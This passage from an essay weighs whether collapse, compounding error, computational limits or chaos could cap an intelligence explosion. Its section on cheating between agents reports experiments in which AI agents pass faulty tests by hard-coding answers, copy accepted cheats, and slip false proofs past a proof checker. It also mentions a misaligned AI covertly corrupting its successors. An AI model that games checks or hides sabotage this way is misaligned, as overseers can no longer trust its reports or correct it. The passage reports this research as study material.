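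Collapse is also only one possible result. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), Tainter named two outcomes for a problem-solving system: it either gets growing supplies of energy or collapses. By 2003 he had added a third, deliberate simplification, according to a talk summary in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Dr. Joseph A. Tainter on models of collapse resiliency and sustainability* (2003).

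AI development so far looks most like growth sustained by larger supplies, because labs have made progress by using ever more computing power and electricity. This cannot continue forever on one planet, but a shortage would more naturally cause progress to level off than to collapse. AI companies can also simplify more easily than an empire can. They can retire an expensive model and run a smaller one, while an empire that dismisses its army or tax collectors may not survive. Tainter himself warns that there are limits to generalizing across different kinds of systems.

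### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from the field of systems safety, describes the theory's two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or expected. Coupling is tight when one event quickly forces the next and leaves operators little time to intervene. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties, though they may be rare.

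Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

AI systems can be both complex and tightly coupled. Developers cannot predict everything a large model will do, and agents that trade, change software or control equipment can act faster than people can check their actions. Training a model is much more loosely coupled, because engineers can stop a run, return to a saved copy and try again. Perrow's theory therefore applies better to deployed AI systems than to the process of building them.

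Perrow's theory is also about accidents rather than limits to growth. An accident can destroy a reactor without ending nuclear power, and engineers can redesign the next one. Perrow accepted that better organization and equipment had reduced both complexity and tight coupling in air traffic control. To derive a limit on the intelligence explosion from his theory, a critic would have to argue that some accident will stop AI development everywhere, or that every attempt to go beyond some level will end in an accident.

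### A simulation with the threshold written in

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, applied the collapse argument to AI. They simulated systems with scores between 0 and 1 on several benchmarks and used the average score to measure both capability and complexity. Below an average of 0.8, each score usually rises a little at every step. Above 0.8, the equations replace these gains with random changes that average zero. The simulated systems improve steadily until they reach 0.8 and then become erratic.

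The simulated systems became erratic because the researchers built in a threshold at which they would. The researchers state that they did not derive this threshold from data and call it "an arbitrary marker" for the start of volatility. If they had set it at 0.5 or 0.95, the systems would have become erratic there instead, and without one, the systems would have kept improving. The results show what a collapse might look like, but they are not evidence that AI has such a threshold.

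The researchers also developed a method for detecting the change from the scores alone. It identified the change correctly in about 63% of new simulations with 2 benchmarks and about 96% with 20. The method could be useful if AI systems ever became unstable in the same way, but the test shows only that it can find a change the researchers put into the simulation.

Their better evidence comes from earlier research on neural networks. Networks often work best near a boundary between rigid and chaotic behavior, and those in the chaotic range generalize badly and react too strongly to small changes in their input. However, which side of the boundary a network is on depends on how its designers tune it, so a large network can be more stable than a small one.

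Susnjak and colleagues did not expect language models to cross the threshold. They thought performance would more likely level off because the models could not really reason or plan. OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so that reason for expecting an early plateau no longer holds.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments with teams of agents provide more direct evidence about how AI systems fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions required agents to report a faulty test and prohibited code that simply returned the answer the test expected.

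Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which marked a program as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them in the record still cheated.

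Backup systems rely on independent failures. Suppose three agents each do the same task so that one can correct another. If each cheats 4% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will cheat about once in 15,600 tasks. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats 94% of the time, all three will cheat in 83% of tasks, so the extra agents add almost no protection.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12% after three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

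The failures came from what agents saw of one another's work, and team size did not seem to be the cause. When agents saw an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. This fits May's criterion, in which the number and strength of connections matter but size alone does not.

The networks didn't collapse, either. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes, though, that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely than a competing OpenAI model to copy cheats, so no single model is reliably immune. The experiments show that agents can fail together even when each rarely fails alone, but not that a larger or more intelligent system would stop working. Every task also had a deliberately faulty test.

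Connections between agents can also spread corrections. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and added their proofs to a shared library. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the proof checker, and others copied the method from the library. Other agents then examined the false proofs, warned their peers and proposed repairs. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, these agents used the same channels that had spread the cheat, and the researchers warned that removing such channels would encourage agents to create hidden ones.

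The agents who noticed the cheating did not have the tools to stop it. In Vaid's experiments, a warning held cheating to 20% when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% of agents cheated after the same warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted. Checks therefore work better before a system accepts an error than afterward. How such effects change with scale is largely unknown. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* expects that interactions between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

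### Backups, rollback and rival systems

An AI developer can prepare for breakdown in ways that a species or an empire cannot. The simplest is to keep a copy of every version. Suppose that half of all attempts to build the next generation destroy the system. The chance of getting through ten generations without copies is then about one in a thousand. A developer who keeps copies can go back one version after each failure and needs about 20 attempts to complete the ten generations, so the process takes twice as long as it would with no failures.

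If a system that collapses can be rolled back to an earlier version, the collapse only delays progress, unless every attempt to go further also fails. To argue for a lasting limit, a critic must therefore claim that no possible design works above some level of complexity. Vaid's results also suggest that a fresh start can remove a bad habit. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

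However, people have to notice the failure while a safe version still exists and works. Manheim points out in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that software faults can remain hidden through many versions. By the time someone finds one, the last safe version may be four or five versions back and may not run on current hardware or with newer programs. Gradual degradation from repeated copying or retraining could be harder to notice than a crash. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a single AI with the wrong goals might deliberately corrupt all its successors and would have a reason to hide this.

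Extra copies of each part are another defense. Suppose a system works only if all its parts work, and each part has a 1% chance of failing. The table shows the chance that the whole system fails. In the last column, a tenth of each part's failures also disable its backup.

| Parts | No backups | Independent backups | Backups with some shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
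| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% | 66% |

A large system with independent backups can be more reliable than a much smaller one without them, and a third copy of each part would reduce the risk further. More copies do little to prevent shared failures, because copies of the same software have the same faults. Manheim gives an example from 2011, when carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the Japanese tsunami had shut down.

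Competition between AI labs makes it unlikely that one lab's internal breakdown would stop all AI progress, but it offers much less protection against a fault that many labs share. If 20 labs each had a 90% chance of collapse and the outcomes were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one lab survived. The survivors could also learn from the others' mistakes. But labs share chip suppliers, training methods and much of their data, so the outcomes may not be independent. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports an experiment in which models from several companies developed similar habits of ignoring a rule.

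### Why fragility is not the same as safety

The collapse argument offers little reassurance about superintelligent machines unless the breakdown comes early and does little damage. If AI becomes dangerous at one level of capability and unstable only at ten times that level, the collapse would come too late to prevent the danger. The collapse could also be a disaster in itself if people have come to depend on the system.

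Manheim's fragile world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to destroy it becomes almost certain. It builds on Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which a single invention may destroy the civilization that develops it. Manheim argues that many useful inventions can together create a system that fails all at once, even if none of them is that dangerous on its own.

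A family farm, for example, once depended on a few people, some animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from its neighbors if something went wrong. Modern farms rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If the servers failed, a dairy farm might lose its supply records and be unable to feed its cows, and every farm using the same service would have the problem at once.

For a complete collapse, Manheim requires three conditions:

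- Society cannot return to simpler systems.
- Failures are rare enough that systems become very complex before one occurs.
- Failures spread from one system to another or have a common cause.

A company that invests moderately in reliability fails less often, so it keeps expanding and connecting its systems, and its eventual failure is larger. Companies also have little reason to invest enough, because a company can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others.

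The hypothesis is far from proven. Manheim acknowledges that it rests on assumptions, and that it would be false if hidden faults became easy to find or if society became rich enough to afford ample reserves. AI might bring about either, by searching software for faults far more thoroughly than people can or by making society rich enough to pay for backups that are now too expensive. But AI could also encourage people to hand over work that they then forget how to do. If AI ran the power grid, the food supply and the design of its own successors, its breakdown might well end the intelligence explosion, but it would also bring down those services.

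## Errors that accumulate when systems rewrite or retrain themselves

A system that never grows can still break down if it keeps rewriting itself, because each version may inherit the last one's errors and add its own. Neither May's criterion, which counts connections, nor von Neumann's complication threshold covers this danger. Biologists have studied this buildup of errors since the 1970s in molecules that copy themselves, and AI researchers have more recently found a similar problem in models that train on their own output.

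### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genetic message can be before copying errors destroy it. Imagine RNA molecules competing for the same raw materials. The best sequence makes copies σ times as fast as the others and is N sites long. If the chance of copying one site correctly is q, the chance of copying all of them correctly is q^N. For every copy that a competitor makes, the best sequence therefore makes σ × q^N perfect copies of itself, and it survives only if:

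σ × q^N > 1

If u is the error rate per site, so that q = 1 − u, the longest message that selection can preserve is approximately:

N_max = ln(σ) / u

If the best sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its competitors and the error rate is 0.001 per site, the limit on its length is about 2,300 sites. At 3,000 sites, only 5% of its copies would be perfect, so it would make half as many perfect copies as a competitor makes copies of any kind. The best sequence would then disappear, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

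A larger advantage helps little, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. A thousandfold advantage raises the limit to about 6,900 sites, while an error rate ten times lower raises it to 23,000.

The limit is also higher when some errors do no harm. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, extended the formula to include harmless errors. If 40% of single errors are harmless, the limit in the example rises from 2,300 to about 3,800 sites. They tested the extended formula by simulating 10,000 molecules with 76 sites each. The formula predicted that the best type would die out at an error rate of 5% per site, and in the simulation it died out between 4.5% and 4.8%. They also found that the share of harmless errors falls as RNA sequences get longer, so harmless errors can't raise the limit indefinitely.

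The formula gives the length of message that a population can keep. It ignores mutations that improve the molecule, so it can't be used to predict how quickly the population might find a better message.

### How error correction moves the limit

The limit depends on the error rate, which better copying can lower. Suppose a copier makes three copies of every site and takes a majority vote. If errors are independent and occur at one site in a thousand, two of the three copies will be wrong at about three sites in a million. The limit for a tenfold advantage then rises from 2,300 sites to about 770,000.

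Coronaviruses have an enzyme that corrects errors by removing wrongly copied letters. Their genomes reach 32,000 sites, while most families of RNA viruses have genomes shorter than 15,000. *Mutation Rates, Mutation Frequencies, and Proofreading-Repair Activities in RNA Virus Genetics* (Domingo, García-Crespo and colleagues, 2021) reports that when researchers disabled this enzyme in a mouse coronavirus, mutations became about 15 times as frequent and the virus reproduced poorly. It survived, however, and later grew better in the laboratory without regaining the enzyme. SARS-CoV-2 seems less tolerant of the loss, since *Recovery of proofreading-impaired SARS-CoV-2 reveals a mutator phenotype* (2026) reports that it needs a minimum of proofreading activity to be viable. The enzyme may also help coronaviruses evade the immune system, so copying errors may not be the only reason SARS-CoV-2 needs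 it.

Biologists have struggled to establish where the limit lies for real viruses. *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism* (Petrone, Grove and colleagues, 2024) describes a virus with about 40,000 sites and no known way to correct errors. This is consistent with Eigen's formula. With a tenfold advantage, a genome of that length needs an error rate below about one in 17,000, which is within the range of one in a thousand to one in a million that Domingo and colleagues give for RNA viruses. But the virus is a counterexample to the idea that an RNA virus without proofreading cannot exceed 30,000 sites. *Genome sizes of animal RNA viruses reflect phylogenetic constraints* suggests that viruses may have other ways around the threshold.

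Error correction leads to a puzzle about the origin of life. An accurate copying mechanism needs a long message to describe it, but a molecule can't preserve a long message without an accurate copying mechanism. *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* (Wolf and Koonin, 2007) describes how evolution can solve this problem in small steps. A slightly more accurate copier is useful immediately because it wastes fewer copies. It can also preserve a slightly longer genome, which can then encode an even better copier. It is still unclear how this cycle began, since even the simplest modern copying systems are very complex.

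The cycle resembles an intelligence explosion because each improvement makes the next one possible. For it to continue, the error rate per site must halve every time the genome doubles in length. Life seems to have managed this over a wide range of genome lengths. Domingo and colleagues cite measurements by the geneticist John Drake showing that DNA viruses and microbes all have about 0.003 mutations per genome each time they reproduce. The larger genomes must therefore be copied proportionally more accurately.

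Copying errors are hardly a problem for AI, because a computer can compare a copied file with the original and try again if they differ. A developer can also store the original safely, whereas in Eigen's population inferior copies crowd out the original.

Suppose an AI system repeatedly rewrites a million-line program, and each rewrite adds an average of one harmful fault. Without tests to catch these faults, the chance that the program has none after ten rewrites is about one in 22,000. If tests catch 99% of them, that chance rises to about 90%. But the tests can't simply compare the new program with the old one, as they could with a copy, because an improved program is supposed to be different. They need some other standard of what counts as better.

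### Model collapse, one round at a time

Retraining can also degrade a system through its data. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety that can occur when generative models train on the output of earlier models. A simple example has a model that learns how often different animals appear in a text from 100 random mentions. Its successor learns from 100 mentions that the model generates, and so on:

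1. An animal that accounts for 1% of mentions has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. For one that accounts for 10%, the chance is only about one in 38,000.
2. If an animal is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can mention it.
3. The shares of the remaining animals also change by chance, and each model treats the latest shares as correct.
4. More animals disappear over time, until every mention is of the same one.

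Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how fast models lose variety over rounds of retraining. They measure variety as the chance that two random samples differ. If each model learns from N samples, variety falls on average by 1/N of its current value each round. With 100 samples, 37% of the original variety remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

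Larger samples slow the loss. With a million samples, variety falls by 0.01% in 100 rounds. Yet an animal that accounts for one mention in a million has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. A model could therefore seem almost unchanged on common subjects while losing rare facts.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* points out that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, because a self-model can't recover rare cases that the training data no longer contain.

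In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models collapse when they train on data generated by earlier models. This made many people worry about the growing amount of AI-written text online. But Zenil and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data, since collapse can occur when synthetic data replaces it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it can prevent collapse.

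The animal example shows why. Suppose every round adds 100 generated mentions to the pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. No animal can disappear from the pool, and each new sample matters less as the pool grows. On average, variety then falls by less than 0.7% in total, however many rounds follow. The original mentions become a tiny share of the pool, but they had already shaped the mentions added in the early rounds. But by the hundredth round the pool is about a hundred times as large, so training on all of it takes much more computation.

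Work published in 2025 supported keeping old data and explored other remedies. One group edited individual tokens instead of having a model generate whole new texts. The various experiments do not contradict each other, because they tested different ways of updating a model. Some training methods do cause model collapse, but using synthetic data does not by itself cause it.

### What Zenil's argument proves

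Zenil and colleagues argue that self-training alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Let Q be the distribution of a model's outputs, and suppose that a successor with distribution R trains only to predict those outputs. With unlimited samples, its average prediction error, or loss, is:

Loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the predecessor's outputs, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from its predecessor, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the number of samples is finite and each round replaces all the old data, the copy is imperfect and variety falls, as in the animal example. A copy may occasionally be better by chance, but nothing in the process favors better copies.

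They also calculate how much outside information would prevent the decline. If a fraction α of the training data in each round comes from a fixed, correct source, and sampling errors are negligible, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. When α is always 1%, 37% of the original error remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

The error can disappear even if the fraction shrinks toward zero. This happens if the fraction is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains. The outcome depends on whether the fractions add up to infinity, as with Yampolskiy's shrinking gains. With finite samples, sampling errors must also become small compared with the outside correction.

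The conclusion about self-training is correct under its assumptions, but it applies to few systems that anyone would use to improve AI. It assumes that the successor only imitates its predecessor. If anything independent selects the better outputs, the successor trains on a different distribution, and the best possible successor is no longer a copy of its predecessor. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that every self-training system collapses. They exempt programs that learn chess or Go by playing themselves, because the rules determine who wins. They also exempt systems that test their code by running it, submit proofs to a proof checker or carry out experiments. According to the paper, the Fable and Astra models already combine language models with components that provide such checks.

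The paper includes a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program started with the first eight digits of a sequence and added one piece of evidence in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, it got 54% of later digits right, barely better than guessing. It got 99% right when it received one true digit per round. When it could also choose which digit to receive, it found every rule and got 100% right.

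It isn't surprising that true digits helped, because 14 yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to single out one of the 11,250 possible rules. The more useful finding is that all three versions, including the one that learned almost nothing, agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted. A self-training system may therefore be unable to detect its own failure by checking its beliefs for consistency.

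### Why checking can be easier than producing

Self-improvement can continue without new human data if the system can recognize a good answer more easily than it can produce one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, finding a proof may take years, while a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

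This difference lets a weak system produce good training data. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving a given problem at least once. If a perfect checker discards the failures, the successor trains only on correct solutions, although about 95% of the attempts were wrong.

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase the information that data contain about the outside world. But the truths of mathematics follow from its axioms, so a system can discover them by calculation alone. It can also calculate whether a program gives the right output for a given input. In these fields a system may learn a great deal before it needs new observations.

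A real checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, and this matters more as problems get harder. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct if the checker accepts every correct answer and a small share of wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

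A checker that works well on easy problems can fill the training data with errors on hard ones. To stay useful, it has to accept wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones. A self-improving system will therefore need more accurate checkers as it takes on harder problems, just as a longer genome needs more accurate copying.

The table also assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. In practice, a model trained on accepted answers learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, including errors the checker consistently misses. Using a second AI model as the checker may not help much if the two have similar weaknesses. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted simple sequences of digits. The models' departures from a reference set of rules were correlated at 0.47 within model families and 0.29 between them. Zenil and colleagues describe this result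 as exploratory, but it is a reason to be careful about letting a model grade models from its own family.

### Where no reliable check exists

The quality of a literary translation is hard to check. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent. The models also moved the translations toward their own way of writing, whether or not that corrected mistakes in the draft. Repeated revision could therefore keep making a text read better while leaving errors of meaning in place.

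Researchers have responded by relying less on a model's evaluation of its own work. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, almost every new system that criticizes its own output uses some outside evidence, such as a document it has looked up or the result of running a program. Unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful when the requirements are explicit, such as a word limit.

In other fields a check exists but is slow or depends on scarce experts. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers. The company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems to create tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, and there are few to hire. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He expects the need for such data to lengthen an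 intelligence explosion by several years.

Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He expects that an AI system that can master AI research would have learned a general way to learn, and might need only a small sample of human-generated tasks to confirm that the method works elsewhere. This is plausible, but a small sample can miss rare failures. If a system passes all of 300 representative tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate might be acceptable for one version of a system, but not for a hundred successive versions if each could pass an undetected failure to the next.

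The checks also have to change as a system enters new fields. The rules of chess are fixed, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar disease has to decide what to measure and what would count as a cure. If the system also writes the tests for its successors, their scores may rise because the tests have become easier. A proof checker doesn't fully solve this problem, since it can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem states what people wanted to know.

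### When accumulated error is a hard bound

Accumulated error is a hard bound only for a system that can't change the conditions that produce it. At a fixed error rate and selective advantage, a replicating molecule can't preserve a sequence longer than Eigen's limit. Similarly, training by pure imitation doesn't favor improvements, however much computing power it uses. Either result would put a hard limit on AI only if developers couldn't lower the error rate, keep the original data or test the system against anything outside it, and they already do all three.

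Preventing errors from accumulating takes negligible resources when a system is copied. Retraining takes more, including storage for old data and computing time to generate more answers than the system will use. The resources needed to check the results depend on the field. In mathematics and much of programming, computers can do most of the checking, so it may get cheaper as computing does. In medicine, a treatment meant to prevent a disease over five years may need a five-year trial. Ten rounds of improvement that each depended on such a trial would take 50 years, even if the AI designed each new treatment in a minute.

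Slow checks like these would prevent an explosion in that field without limiting what AI could eventually achieve there. Better AI might also speed them up by finding early signs that predict the result of a long trial, or by building simulations accurate enough to replace some experiments. But people would have to compare those substitutes with real outcomes before relying on them, and at first that would take as long as the trials themselves.

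## Limits that computation and prediction place on any intelligence

No AI, however advanced, can have a method that determines for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have proved this and other limits on calculation and learning, and scientists have found limits on forecasting. Critics often cite these limits as reasons why an intelligence explosion must end, because they apply to every possible machine. That follows only if AI systems would have to do something these limits rule out to keep improving AI.

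### Undecidable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. Suppose somebody claims to have written such a checker. Then it's possible to write a second program that runs the checker on the second program's own code. The second program runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about it either way.

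The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but there could still be methods that work for most of the programs people want to write. For example, it is easy to see that a program that counts to ten will stop. An AI that redesigns itself faces the same limit as human programmers. It can't check every possible successor, but it needs only one good successor that it can check.

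Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a similar result about learning. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a computer can easily generate a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit of that sequence wrong, so no program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate.

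Legg also showed that a predictor must be about n digits long to learn every sequence that a program of up to n digits can generate. This supports one premise of the collapse argument, that more intelligence requires more complexity. But Legg proved that such a predictor exists for every n, so a longer program can exceed any given level of predictive power. These predictors have unlimited time, however. The one in the proof runs every program of up to n digits, and at 100 digits there are more than 10^30 of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a practical machine could get very far.

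Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of predictors beyond some level of complexity. Under this theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A very capable AI might therefore be unable to prove that its successor is better, but it could still test the successor, which is how AI developers compare their models today.

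### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that an intelligence explosion is therefore impossible.

The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. Suppose someone predicts that each coin flip will repeat the one before. If all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, this method is right half the time, like every other method. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same method is right 82% of the time, and someone who notices the bias and always predicts heads is right 90%.

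MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes the same point with a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Someone who considers all sequences equally likely must still give tails a 50% chance on the next flip. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates probabilities from past outcomes, gives tails a chance of about one in a thousand. In a world with regularities, Laplace's rule predicts far better. MIRI adds that people can walk on the Moon, even though they did not evolve there, because the Moon follows the same physical laws as the Earth.

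The theorem shows that intelligence depends on regularities in the world, and that a method that does well on some problems must do worse on others, though these are mostly patternless problems that nobody needs to solve. If the theorem ruled out superhuman intelligence, it would also rule out people being better than octopuses at a wide range of tasks.

### Problems whose cost grows exponentially

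Some problems are solvable in principle but quickly become too large for any computer as they grow. Suppose a shipping company wants to fill a container as fully as possible from a set of n crates. It can include or leave out each crate, so there are 2^n combinations. If a computer can check every combination of 50 crates in an hour, a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about 60 crates in the same time, because ten more crates multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. A computer a million times as powerful could handle about 70.

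A better method can help more than a better computer. Splitting the crates into two halves and matching combinations from each half reduces the work to roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so the original computer could handle almost 100 crates. But the work still grows exponentially. A thousandfold increase in computing power now adds 20 crates instead of 10.

No one knows whether much faster methods exist for many problems of this kind, an open question called P versus NP. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for some other problems, such as perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size.

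Ramez Naam used this kind of growth in an early essay against the intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. A machine twice as intelligent as its human designers would do twice as much work in the same time, so it could design a machine only 1.41 times as intelligent as the humans, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam therefore concluded that the process would fizzle out.

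The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could do better than 70% by copying itself. Naam assumes that each machine starts from nothing and has a fixed amount of time and hardware. If the machines build on earlier work instead, total work grows at a rate proportional to intelligence, and intelligence is the square root of total work, so intelligence grows linearly, as in Yudkowsky's model with an exponent of 0.5. If the work needed doubled with every extra unit of intelligence, growth would be roughly logarithmic, and each doubling of the elapsed time would add about one unit. In both cases, intelligence on fixed hardware grows without a ceiling but doesn't explode. Nobody has shown that designing intelligence is as hard as either case assumes.

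### Gwern's replies to the complexity argument

Gwern breaks the broader argument into steps and disputes each one. The steps are that most important problems require steeply more computation as they get larger, that even the best machine can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than people can, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards add up to little over time.

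The first reply is that an approximate answer is often good enough. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and the number of possible routes grows even faster than the number of crate combinations. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one, a difference too small to matter to a shipping company. This reply fails where only an exact answer has value, as with an encryption key, which is useless if even one digit is wrong.

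Most problems are also much easier than the worst case. A planning program described in 2012 solved one problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables in under 15 seconds, because it never had to undo a choice. Complexity theory usually describes how the work needed for the hardest cases grows with problem size, but everyday problems often have structure that a program can use. Encryption is again an exception, because cryptographers look for problems whose typical cases are hard.

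Changing the problem can help even then. Gwern points out that spy agencies rarely need to solve the mathematics behind a code, because they can steal the key, tamper with the hardware or find a bug in the software. Similarly, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow markings its owner puts on the floor. This works well when someone controls the surroundings, but it requires a substitute problem that is easier and still useful, and there may not be one.

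The last reply is that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

The effect is weaker for a smaller advantage. A player who wins 55% of games wins only 59% of five-game matches, but 84% of 101-game matches and about 99% of 501-game matches. Small advantages therefore matter more in contests that repeat many times, such as trading, than in one-time decisions.

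*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish searched 100 positions at different depths. Once a search covered about half a million board positions, each further doubling changed the program's choice of move only about 5% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence of diminishing returns, but it also estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a changed move isn't always a better one.

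Gwern's replies refute the claim that complexity makes advanced AI harmless, but they are weaker evidence that an explosion will happen. A chess program that wins almost every match gets high returns from the ability it already has, but winning matches doesn't make it easier to write a better program. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent.

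### Chaos and the range of forecasts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, then a forecast that starts with a measurement error e stays within an acceptable error E for:

Forecast time = d × log₂(E/e)

If forecast errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about 20 days (2 × log₂(1,000)). A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Greater intelligence can't extend the forecast unless it improves the measurements, the instruments or the understanding of the system.

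*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling for any intelligence. Nobody can measure anything with perfect precision. Heat and quantum effects make the smallest details unpredictable, and chaos can enlarge that uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

Even in a simplified pinball machine, a tiny error can quickly make prediction impossible. Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters and at least 5 centimeters from the others. An error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the first error is the size of an atom, or 10^(−10) meters, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5^12 times as large, or about 2.4 centimeters. By then nobody can predict whether the ball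 will hit the next disk, and neither could a superintelligent player with a perfect simulation.

For the weather the limit may be even stricter. As Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Suppose that a weather model is accurate for 7 days, and that each halving of its grid reveals smaller motions whose errors grow twice as fast. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, and so on:

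7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 14 days

This is the same series as in Walsh's argument. Under the logarithmic rule, better measurement always extends the forecast, but here even infinitely fine measurement cannot extend it past two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. The adjusted forecasts had some skill for at least 33 days, and their average error at ten days fell by 86%.

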